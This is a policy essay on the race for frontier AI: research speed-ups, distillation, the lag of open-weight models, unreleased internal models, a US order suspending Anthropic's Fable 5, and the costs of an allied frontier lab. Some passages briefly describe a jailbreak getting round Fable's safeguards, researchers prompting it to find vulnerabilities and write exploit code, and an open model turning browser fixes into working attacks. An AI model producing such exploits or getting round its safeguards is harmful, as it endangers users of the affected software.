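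Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies selling access to closed models could also pull ahead by training them directly on feedback from users. A developer that publishes its weights does not see how people use the copies they run themselves.

There is now some evidence for Segal's other condition, AI that speeds up AI research. METR, the American testing group, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on models, compute and staffing. METR's heavily redacted *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*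 (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the pace had been nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

How far AI-assisted research would widen a lead depends on how much slightly older AI speeds up the followers' research. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead and progresses at twice the old pace, while the follower stays at the old pace. After a year the leader has made 24 months of old-pace progress and the follower 12, so the gap has grown from three months of progress to fifteen. But the follower also has AI to help with its research, only a few months behind the leader's. If that raises the follower's pace to 1.8 times the old one, the gap after a year is 5.4 months. Anyone who expects the leader to pull far ahead therefore has to believe that the newest model speeds up research much more than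 the one before it.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier, citing METR's estimates as a reason. They all now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, at least one company will have AI so good at research that the company would rather lose its human researchers than the AI.

Others doubt that benchmark results carry over to research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Deciding what is worth testing is a large part of research, but when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful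 (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When METR included models from all developers in its calculation, the speed-up fell from about 2 to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

### What spreads it

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. He reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. A run of that size would take about 39 days on 100,000 chips, if each did 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. That cluster would be large, but far smaller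 than the biggest ones.

Some of the gain comes from what developers do after the main training stage. A Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives an example from OpenAI. After that stage, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index Anthropic uses to combine many tests. The difference came from further training through trial and error, which other developers quickly learned to do.

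An outside estimate by Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. This makes it possible to convert a shortage of compute into a delay. If two developers always use equally good algorithms and one has *r* times as much compute, the poorer one reaches the richer one's level after:

delay in years = ln *r* / ln 6

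America's share of compute in 2025 was five times China's, which would put Chinese developers about 11 months behind. On most public tests, they trail by much less. They may spend more of their compute on their best models, or they may be benefiting from the leaders' work.

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and trial-and-error training. A follower that learns which experiments worked can skip the ones that failed. Cheap final training runs therefore help followers only as long as the leaders' discoveries reach them.

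Discoveries spread partly through people. An engineer who moves to a competitor cannot legally take the model's weights, but will remember which methods worked. Anthropic evidently believes that such knowledge can help rivals even when no chips or code come with it. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

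Staff who change jobs probably spread knowledge more among companies in one country than across borders. According to Segal, China trains nearly half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. American companies would lose part of that advantage if more Chinese researchers stayed in China.

#### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers, without needing access to the stronger model's weights. Companies commonly use this technique to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competitors.

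On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to a November 2026 Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In the same report, an unnamed American official said Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

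Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 was a distilled copy and attributes the model's gains to its own architecture. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, lists four of Moonshot's technical innovations and argues that distillation can help a company follow but not lead. 佘 also points out that Moonshot released a much better successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation.

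This is some evidence that Chinese developers can do more than copy, but it is weaker than it looks, because a company can design an original architecture and still train it on answers from another company's model. Moonshot might also have collected such answers before the defences improved, and nobody outside the companies knows how well those defences work.

#### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights spreads its abilities further than anything else, because the developer can't take them back. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Its earlier model had 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot describes the new one as in the three-trillion class (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about three terabytes of memory. A ministry could run the model on a cluster of good chips, but a village school could not.

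Dangerous abilities spread in the same way. According to a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October 2026, the open-weight Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six of its releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The code for such fixes becomes public before most users receive the update.

### How far behind the followers are

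*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

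These figures change every day. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind, simply because time had passed. Measuring the lag on a follower's release day therefore makes the follower look better than it usually is. When Moonshot launched the model in October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, ahead of the best models OpenAI and Google then sold and three points behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

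An average over time avoids this problem. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. Its earlier estimate was three months. But the gap has changed abruptly in the past. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports a peak of 9.8 months with DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024. Raschka puts DeepSeek's R1 model, released the next month, only 130 days behind.

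The choice of test matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer lag may be the better guide to unfamiliar work.

In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Part of such a gap can be deliberate. Maier reports that Moonshot measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working attacks and reduced this ability before publishing the weights. A foreign government that downloads the model gets the weaker version, whereas the Chinese authorities might be able to ask Moonshot for the original.

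### What a lag of a few months is worth

A lag in months says little until it is compared with the pace of progress. If ability doubles every *d* months, a follower that is *L* months behind has an ability smaller by a factor of:

2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>

METR measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it can complete. On METR's chart, this length doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the work in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The doubling time is more reliable than the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation,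 whereas an error in the human times could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3.

The table applies the formula with METR's doubling time and with one twice as long, since progress on messy work may be slower.

| Lag | Months | Factor if ability doubles every 4 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Average for open-weight models in 2026 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
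| Best American open-weight model | 6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Open-weight models in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 | 2.8 to 3.4 | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| Open models on secret questions | 8 to 10 | 4.0 to 5.7 | 2.0 to 2.4 |
| A full year | 12 | 8.0 | 2.8 |

A factor of 1.7 means the leader's model can do a 17-hour task when the follower's can do only a 10-hour one. That difference would rarely matter to a tax office or a car maker, and the follower's model would be able to do 17-hour tasks three months later anyway. A factor of 8 is more like the difference between a day's work and more than a week's.

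The factor describes task length, not wealth or power. A country's growth depends on how long a lead lasts and how widely people use the technology. Security often depends on whether one side has an ability that the other lacks completely. Three months with an undisclosed way to break a rival's encryption could give a country a large advantage, whatever the ratio of task lengths.

The same lag also matters more when progress speeds up. If ability doubled every two months, a three-month lag would mean a 2.8-fold difference in ability instead of a 1.7-fold one. Open models have stayed three or four months behind for a long time, but the difference in ability can grow even if the number of months stays the same.

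The leaders seem to have improved much faster in 2026 than their long-run trend. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since September 2024. At that rate, this year's average gap of 8 points would correspond to a lag of about seven months, but the measured lag was four months.

### When the best models are unreleased

All these lags are between models that the public can use. Raschka warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Anthropic's figures now allow an estimate of how much this affects the lags.

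Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic has not released. 机器之心 lists the scores of both these and the released models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Anthropic model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2, the best on sale | November | 179.4 |
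| Internal model | November | 186.3 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is level with Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index. If that also held on Anthropic's index, Kimi would score about 175. The best commercially available model would lead it by 4.8 points and Anthropic's best internal model by 11.7, so counting unreleased models more than doubles the gap.

The lag in months hardly changes, though. Anthropic had an internal model slightly better than Fable 5.1 in August, so its internal models, like its public ones, passed Kimi's present level at least three to four months ago. Its internal models then gained more than 10 points in three months. A follower that improved by 1.9 points a month, as Anthropic's public models did between June and November, would need about six months to match the November model, or ten months at Epoch's long-run rate.

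So a government that looks only at the lag between public models will underestimate how long it would need to catch up. This estimate has weak points because it assumes that two different indexes agree, and because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations. Moonshot and DeepSeek may also have better models than they have released. Outsiders, including most governments, cannot compare the companies' private models.

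OpenAI also has a stronger model that it has not released. Both companies used unreleased models to find the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December, and they could tell the US government about them before anyone else knew. For some purposes, the relevant frontier is the models that only a company's staff and perhaps its home government can use.

### When followers can't see the frontier

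If leading companies kept their best models to themselves for longer, a company that relied on distillation would have nothing new to copy in the meantime. Its lag would be the time the leader withholds a model plus the time it takes to copy it. In September, Anthropic already had an internal model better than Fable 5.2, which it released in November, so it withheld that level of ability for about two months. If copying takes three more months, the lag is five months, or a factor of 2.4 at METR's doubling time. If the leader withheld its models for a year, the lag would be fifteen months and the factor about 13.

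Developers that do their own research would lose much less. They would have fewer good answers to train on, but they could continue to improve their algorithms and their trial-and-error training. The American official and the people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed about which group Moonshot and DeepSeek belong to. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best evidence that at least one Chinese developer can improve without easy access to American outputs. But one release within weeks of stronger defences is a short test, and a year in which American companies sold only older models would be a much better one.

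Followers can also learn from a model they cannot copy. Once OpenAI showed that trial-and-error training produced much better reasoning, its rivals knew the approach was worth pursuing. They would not learn even that much from a model kept completely secret.

Commercial pressure limits how long companies can keep their best models to themselves. An unreleased model earns nothing directly, and a company that withholds its model while competitors sell theirs loses customers. In September and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released a new leading model within weeks of one another. The pressure to release would weaken if a company could gain more by using a model for its own research than by selling it, or if a government restricted sales.

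Safety measures could help the followers catch up. 机器之心 reports that Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic would postpone the first training stage of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Six weeks is almost half of Kimi's 93-day lag. If Moonshot continued at full speed and Anthropic's other research did not make up the time, the gap could shrink considerably. American companies that want to slow down therefore have a reason to want Chinese companies to slow down too.

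### Countries and companies compared

The strongest systems look firmly concentrated in a few countries for now. The three leading companies are all American, and the only developers a few months behind them are American or Chinese. By Segal's figures, the rest of the world has a tenth of the compute. No European, Japanese or Canadian model is among the leaders on any of these measures. Open weights let other countries use American and Chinese models, but do not give them the ability to build the next version.

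China's best model is only three months behind on public scores, but its position is less secure than that suggests because its largest data centres are far smaller than America's. It can probably stay close if algorithms continue to matter most. Its shortage of chips would hurt it much more if AI systems were doing the experimenting and the number of experiments a company can run became decisive. Sullivan and Feldman argue that export controls would be essentially useless if China developed its own source of compute, but could still gain time if it was catching up through distillation or theft.

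The lead is less stable among companies. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis gave 58 points to Anthropic's best model, 55 to Moonshot's, and 53 each to OpenAI's and Google's. 佘 recalls that Google had seemed to be falling behind before Gemini 4 brought it back. With four companies within five points of one another, none has a monopoly, though one could still gain it if automated research widened its lead. METR's evidence comes from a single company, so it can't show whether the others are speeding up as much.

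Being rich and American does not guarantee a company a place among the leaders either. Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44, well below Moonshot's model, although it did not test the stronger Full version. SpaceX owns the world's largest AI data centre and develops the Grok models, yet it is not among the three leaders. Amazon has enormous resources, but its best open-weight model is six months behind. Capital and chips are necessary, but these companies have both and still lack something, most likely the accumulated know-how that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

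Competition between American companies protects foreign governments well against high prices and poor service, but it offers little protection against the US government, whose orders bind all of those companies. The only other systems of nearly equal quality are Chinese, and access to them depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights.

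## Whether other countries could rely on imported AI

The third premise is that outsiders cannot count on permission to use the best systems. Most countries will import frontier AI for years whether or not they decide to build their own, so the important question is how a supplier or its government could exploit that dependence. The policy researcher Anton Leicht distinguishes three risks in *Import Imperatives*. A supplier can later raise its prices or sell a weaker version, as software companies do. It can ration its service when computing power is short, as oil exporters hold back supply. Or it can cut a country off, as Russia did with gas. A supplier's government can also threaten any of these to win concessions on trade or defence.

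A country can store gas for the winter, but it can't stockpile AI, because a computer has to produce each answer when somebody asks for it. The threat therefore grows as more work depends on AI. Suppose a share *a* of a country's output needs imported AI, a fallback can do a fraction *f* of that work, and an interruption lasts *T* days. The loss, as a share of one year's output, is roughly:

loss = *a*(1 − *f*)*T* / 365

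| Output that needs imported AI | Share of that work a fallback can do | Loss after 18 days | Loss after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 0.05% | 1% |
| 30% | None | 1.5% | 30% |
| 30% | 80% | 0.3% | 6% |

The US government's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted eighteen days. An importer would rationally accept any demand if it expected to lose less by complying than by refusing, so the table also gives a rough idea of how much a supplier's government could demand.

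### Leicht's argument for dependence

Days after the order, Leicht (2026) set out the argument for owning a frontier system in *The Moonshot*. The argument is that the best AI gives its holders a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the American government has become too volatile for any ally to rely on its permission. A country that accepts both claims, he writes, would conclude that it needs its own frontier system, however high the cost.

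Leicht says nobody contests this logic, and that critics such as himself doubt the premises. The market may develop so that a "fast follower", a developer that stays a steady few months behind the frontier, is enough. The United States may be more reliable than it looks, and allies may be able to negotiate with it. Or today's way of building AI may stop working, which would let other approaches catch up. *Import Imperatives*, written before the order, advises middle powers to import and warns that they are very unlikely to reach the frontier themselves. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht still calls deals with the United States the best option, but he thinks the evidence increasingly favours the worst case and that sceptics have dismissed that case too readily.

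His reasoning is more open to challenge than he acknowledges. A country that owns its model can still depend on the US government for access to chips. It may also lose little by renting a model if it has a decent fallback.

### The Fable 5 order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. Three days later, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department.

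According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

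The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the technique was narrow and revealed only minor software flaws, which other models on sale could also find. It said no developer could release a new model if Washington applied the same standard to everyone. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

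Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic was testing a claim against its own product, but it also reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

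The government has said less. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He also said other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

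#### The legal power

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it confidentially notify one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. One regulation the letter cited concerns military intelligence users in a fixed set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered Canadians and Germans. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

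It is harder to determine whether using a model counts as exporting it. American rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Skilled programmers can do this with much work, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the runnable version as an export of this kind.

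A legal technology company sued on June 23, and a week later the government lifted the controls. That helped Anthropic's customers, but the government kept the power to impose such controls. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary system for showing new models to the government before release.

#### How it ended

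On June 26 the U.S. government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on June 30, and Fable became available worldwide again the next day. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) records the same dates. Foreign organizations waited longer for Mythos because on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its international partners.

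Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in a post quoted by GovCon Wire that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". No law required such approval. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests that Anthropic also had its planned share sale to consider.

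### How allies reacted

Responding to US export controls on Anthropic, the European Commission said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" afterwards (Fortune, 2026). French President Emmanuel Macron called the US order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI (Newsday, 2026). He also warned that American companies could lose value if they switched access off like a light.

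Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one before the general reversal. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that the request had "zero chance", though the phrase comes from one unnamed source in the Telegraph.

At the G7 summit in France that week, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Rose, Rinke and Payne, in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*, cite diplomats who said the partners might be countries or companies. In their joint statement, the leaders promised closer coordination. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) described the scheme as still under discussion.

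Observers disagreed about Washington's motive. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the order was "inaugurating an era" in which America used AI as a weapon against its allies. Leicht thinks Washington acted on a domestic security worry with the quickest tool available and did not seriously consider its allies. The public record fits Leicht's reading better, since the stated concern was a jailbreak and no report describes a demand that allies had to meet to regain access. This should not reassure allies much, because governments can bargain over a deliberate threat but have little to offer when the harm is accidental.

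In September 2026 the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that by mid-October the administration had dropped its request that developers withhold models from the institute until release. Washington had again reversed itself within weeks, so its allies can reasonably expect restrictions to be short but can't plan around them.

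### The H20 chip

An earlier case involved US controls on chips sold to a rival, China. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to comply with existing export limits, but in April 2025 the US government told the company it needed a licence to sell the chip in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant licences, and Lutnick linked the change to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from these sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns.

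Within five months, Washington had stopped the supply of H20 chips, restored it as part of a bargain and taken a share of the price. Chinese companies' existing chips kept working throughout, whereas Fable's users lost their service the same evening. Unlike users of an imported AI service, importers of chips therefore have time to adapt when supply stops.

### Four reasons to rely on imports

**Companies want foreign customers.** Commercial interest probably shortened the interruption to Anthropic's sales, but it did not prevent it. Anthropic objected at once and worked to get its models back on sale, but it obeyed the order within hours, and the settlement tied it more closely to Washington. Leicht wrote before June that a cut-off would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. The damage from a short cut-off looks smaller than he expected, since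 Anthropic's business recovered and it has since released two better versions of Fable.

Several suppliers compete, so customers who lost Fable could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or an older Anthropic model. But Washington can give orders to every American supplier. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. If each of three American suppliers has a 10% chance of failing its customers in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.1%. If there is also a 5% yearly chance that Washington restricts all three, the risk of losing all of them rises to just over 5%, and adding a fourth American supplier would hardly reduce it.

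**Open-weight models are a fallback.** Events in June supported this argument more than the others. Kimi K2.7 stayed freely available, and in a letter urging Washington to lift the curbs, more than 80 cybersecurity leaders from firms including Nvidia and Adobe called Anthropic's models only an incremental advance over rivals such as Kimi, The Next Web reported. But Leicht points out that Chinese companies could stop publishing their best models once other countries depend on them. A copy downloaded earlier would fall further behind newer models each month, and a ministry would need chips to run it and compatible software in place before an emergency began.

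**Some countries that would import AI control parts of the chip supply chain.** The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that factories need for the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory in AI chips, and Japanese firms dominate the supply of several essential chemicals. If these countries together withheld their supplies, the American AI industry could not expand for long.

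China showed that such pressure can work when it restricted exports of rare earths in April 2025. Some carmakers paused production within two months because they held few magnets in stock. A Dutch embargo on ASML's chipmaking machines would work much more slowly. Factories in Taiwan would keep making chips with the machines they had, and American data centres would keep running. Washington could also retaliate, because the machines contain American parts. In June, allied governments reportedly responded with lobbying, pleas and promises of money. An 18-day interruption would have ended before an embargo on machines had much effect. Leverage of this kind is more useful for negotiating a long-term agreement than for ending a sudden cut-off.

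### What an access agreement would contain

Leicht proposes framework agreements between governments and the major AI developers. Each agreement would guarantee the government certain services and set the conditions under which the country's companies buy AI. OpenAI already makes deals with individual countries, but Leicht thinks most of them are too narrow to supply a whole economy. He considers the technology agreement between Britain and the United States the closest model, although it has stalled.

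| Risk | Leicht's remedy | Would it have helped in June 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | Software and data centres that let a customer change its model supplier | Yes, because other models were still on sale |
| Rationed service | Computing power from several countries, some of it at home | No, because the order covered the models wherever they ran |
| Cut-off | Secure local data centres for national security work, and a weaker developer at home or in a close ally | The weaker developer would have; the data centre only if it could legally keep running the model |

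A contract cannot oblige an American company to break American law, so protection against a cut-off requires a commitment from Washington as well as from the developer. They could promise 90 days' notice before any suspension, in which case the June dispute would have ended before any allied customer lost service. But Washington would insist on an exception for emergencies, because no government that thinks a model is dangerous will wait 90 days. It called the June dispute an emergency, so the exception could have applied then.

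A better clause might require emergency measures to treat allies and Americans alike, which is close to what the European Commission asked for. Something similar happened by accident in June. Anthropic could not tell who was foreign, so American firms lost the models too, and their complaints gave Washington a domestic reason to restore access quickly. A company that could check nationality might have cut off only foreigners, and they might have waited longer. The government let American organizations have Mythos back first, which is some evidence for this.

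Vetting would also help. If developers and Washington had agreed in advance on a list of allied hospitals, banks and ministries, an order could have exempted them. The "trusted partners" scheme could become such a list, but few small firms would be likely to qualify, and Washington could still remove organizations from the list.

The most tangible guarantee would be a copy of the weights in a data centre that the importing country controls. The supplier could not then turn the model off remotely, though the country would still depend on it for updates. Developers would worry about theft. American law is also clearer here than it was in June, because weights are much more likely than a model's answers to count as exported technology, according to the Harvard essay. Washington could therefore easily refuse permission to export the copy, but would have trouble recovering it once it was abroad.

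All of these terms work better if Washington would lose something by breaking them, and ASML's machines, memory chips and large prepaid orders could all provide that leverage. Leicht doubts that economic incentives bind the present administration. If he is right, importers should put less effort into penalties than into arrangements that still work after Washington breaks a promise, such as local copies and tested substitutes.

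### A frontier system or a fallback

The June episode was an easy test for importers. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few organizations can have depended on it, and most could go back to the model they had used the week before. The Next Web reported that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost tools without warning. They would have had much more trouble if they had spent two years organizing their work around Fable.

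Even then, a good fallback would limit the damage from a short cut-off, as the table of losses shows. For tax collection, hospital records and payments, reliability matters more than having the best model. A country could keep an open-weight or allied model for these services on its own computers, connect it to the same software as the imported one, and practise switching over.

Leicht would like a developer such as France's Mistral to serve as a joint fallback for European allies. He warns that governments tend to protect a national champion by pushing everyone to use it, which would leave firms with worse tools than their foreign competitors. Governments could avoid this by paying the developer to stay ready as a backup, as they pay for reserve power stations, while letting firms import whatever they prefer.

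Cybersecurity is harder to cover with a fallback. Before the order, organizations in more than 15 countries, including power and water companies, had used Mythos to look for flaws in their systems, according to Rose and colleagues. A fallback that can find most of the flaws still leaves the rest for an attacker with a better model. Allies could reduce this risk without owning such a model if Washington agreed to tell them about the flaws the model found, as American officials did when they briefed Britain on the cryptographic weaknesses in December. But they would still depend on Washington's willingness to share intelligence.

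A long cut-off is more serious because a fallback that does 80% of a frontier system's work today will do a smaller share each year. Even if the fallback keeps pace, the loss in the same table rises from 0.3% after 18 days to 6% after a year. The loss would be larger if automated AI research widened the leaders' advantage. This is the strongest case for owning a frontier system, but it depends on a lasting break between allies, and nothing in 2026 came close to that.

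Owning a frontier system would not end the dependence either. A European or Canadian system would almost certainly run on Nvidia's chips, and the US government could stop new deliveries with another letter like the one about the H20. The chips already installed would keep working, as China's did, so the country would have perhaps a few years, rather than a few hours, to find replacements.

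## What a national or allied frontier system would take

A government that wants its own frontier system needs money, chips, researchers and dependable partners. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimates the price of such a project and proposes that it belong to a coalition of democracies, because he thinks no middle power could pay for it or resist American pressure alone. He thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. The laboratory would run like a private company, and a senior official from each member country would handle relations with the governments. National treasuries would take most of the early risk and own the result, as European states did with the aircraft maker Airbus. They could sell shares later.

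### The $500 billion estimate

Leicht expects the project to cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, in data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts | 275 to 300 |
| Payments to hold political support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented and requisitioned computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
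| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Grid improvements and power generation | 10 |
| Electricity and other energy running costs | 3 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486 to 511 |

The items add up to roughly $500 billion, but some of the smaller ones look wrong. Leicht's staff costs come to $62.5 billion: $2.5 billion for seven founders, $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, $40 billion for 3,000 other employees and $10 billion to compensate recruits for the shares they would give up. But at the $5 million to $8 million a year he suggests, the senior researchers would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. His figure for electricity looks too low. If the data centres opened at a steady pace and ran at full power, they would use about 96 terawatt-hours in four years, which would cost nearly $8 billion at $80 per megawatt-hour. These errors largely cancel out,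 and all are small compared with the cost of the chips.

The chip figures are much more important, and Leicht calls them a best guess. He warns that he is no expert on chips and data centres and that "my numbers might be off by a lot", though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. He assumes the project would need about as much compute as one major American laboratory plans to add. It would have few customers to serve at first, but would need more compute for research. He also calls his staff figures speculation.

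The $80 billion for political support would cover cheaper electricity for households and industry, payments to regions that host data centres, and money for people the project harms. Leicht says these are effectively bribes, but thinks governments could defend much of the spending as ordinary policy.

The coalition could afford the project. The EU, Canada and Australia together produce about $25 trillion a year, so it would take about 0.5% of their output in each of the four years. Spending would have to continue after that. Leicht hopes for a frontier model within two years of the launch, and expects that model to help for about three months before the project needs a better one. If the chips and data centres lasted five years on average, replacing them would cost $55 billion to $60 billion a year. American companies can pay such bills from their sales, but the project's main customers would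 at first be its own governments. Leicht expects it to need subsidies for some time, and perhaps protection from American competitors.

### What money would not buy

Washington could forbid Nvidia to sell the chips. Leicht hopes that Nvidia, which wants a wide range of buyers, would lobby for the sale. He would also have the coalition threaten to withhold ASML's machines and other supplies that the American AI industry needs. If both sides stopped deliveries, though, the coalition would suffer first, since American companies already have huge data centres and the project would have almost none. Negele and colleagues point out other weaknesses: ASML depends on its American laser division, Cymer, US export rules cover many foreign products made with American technology, and EU countries mostly make their own decisions on export controls.

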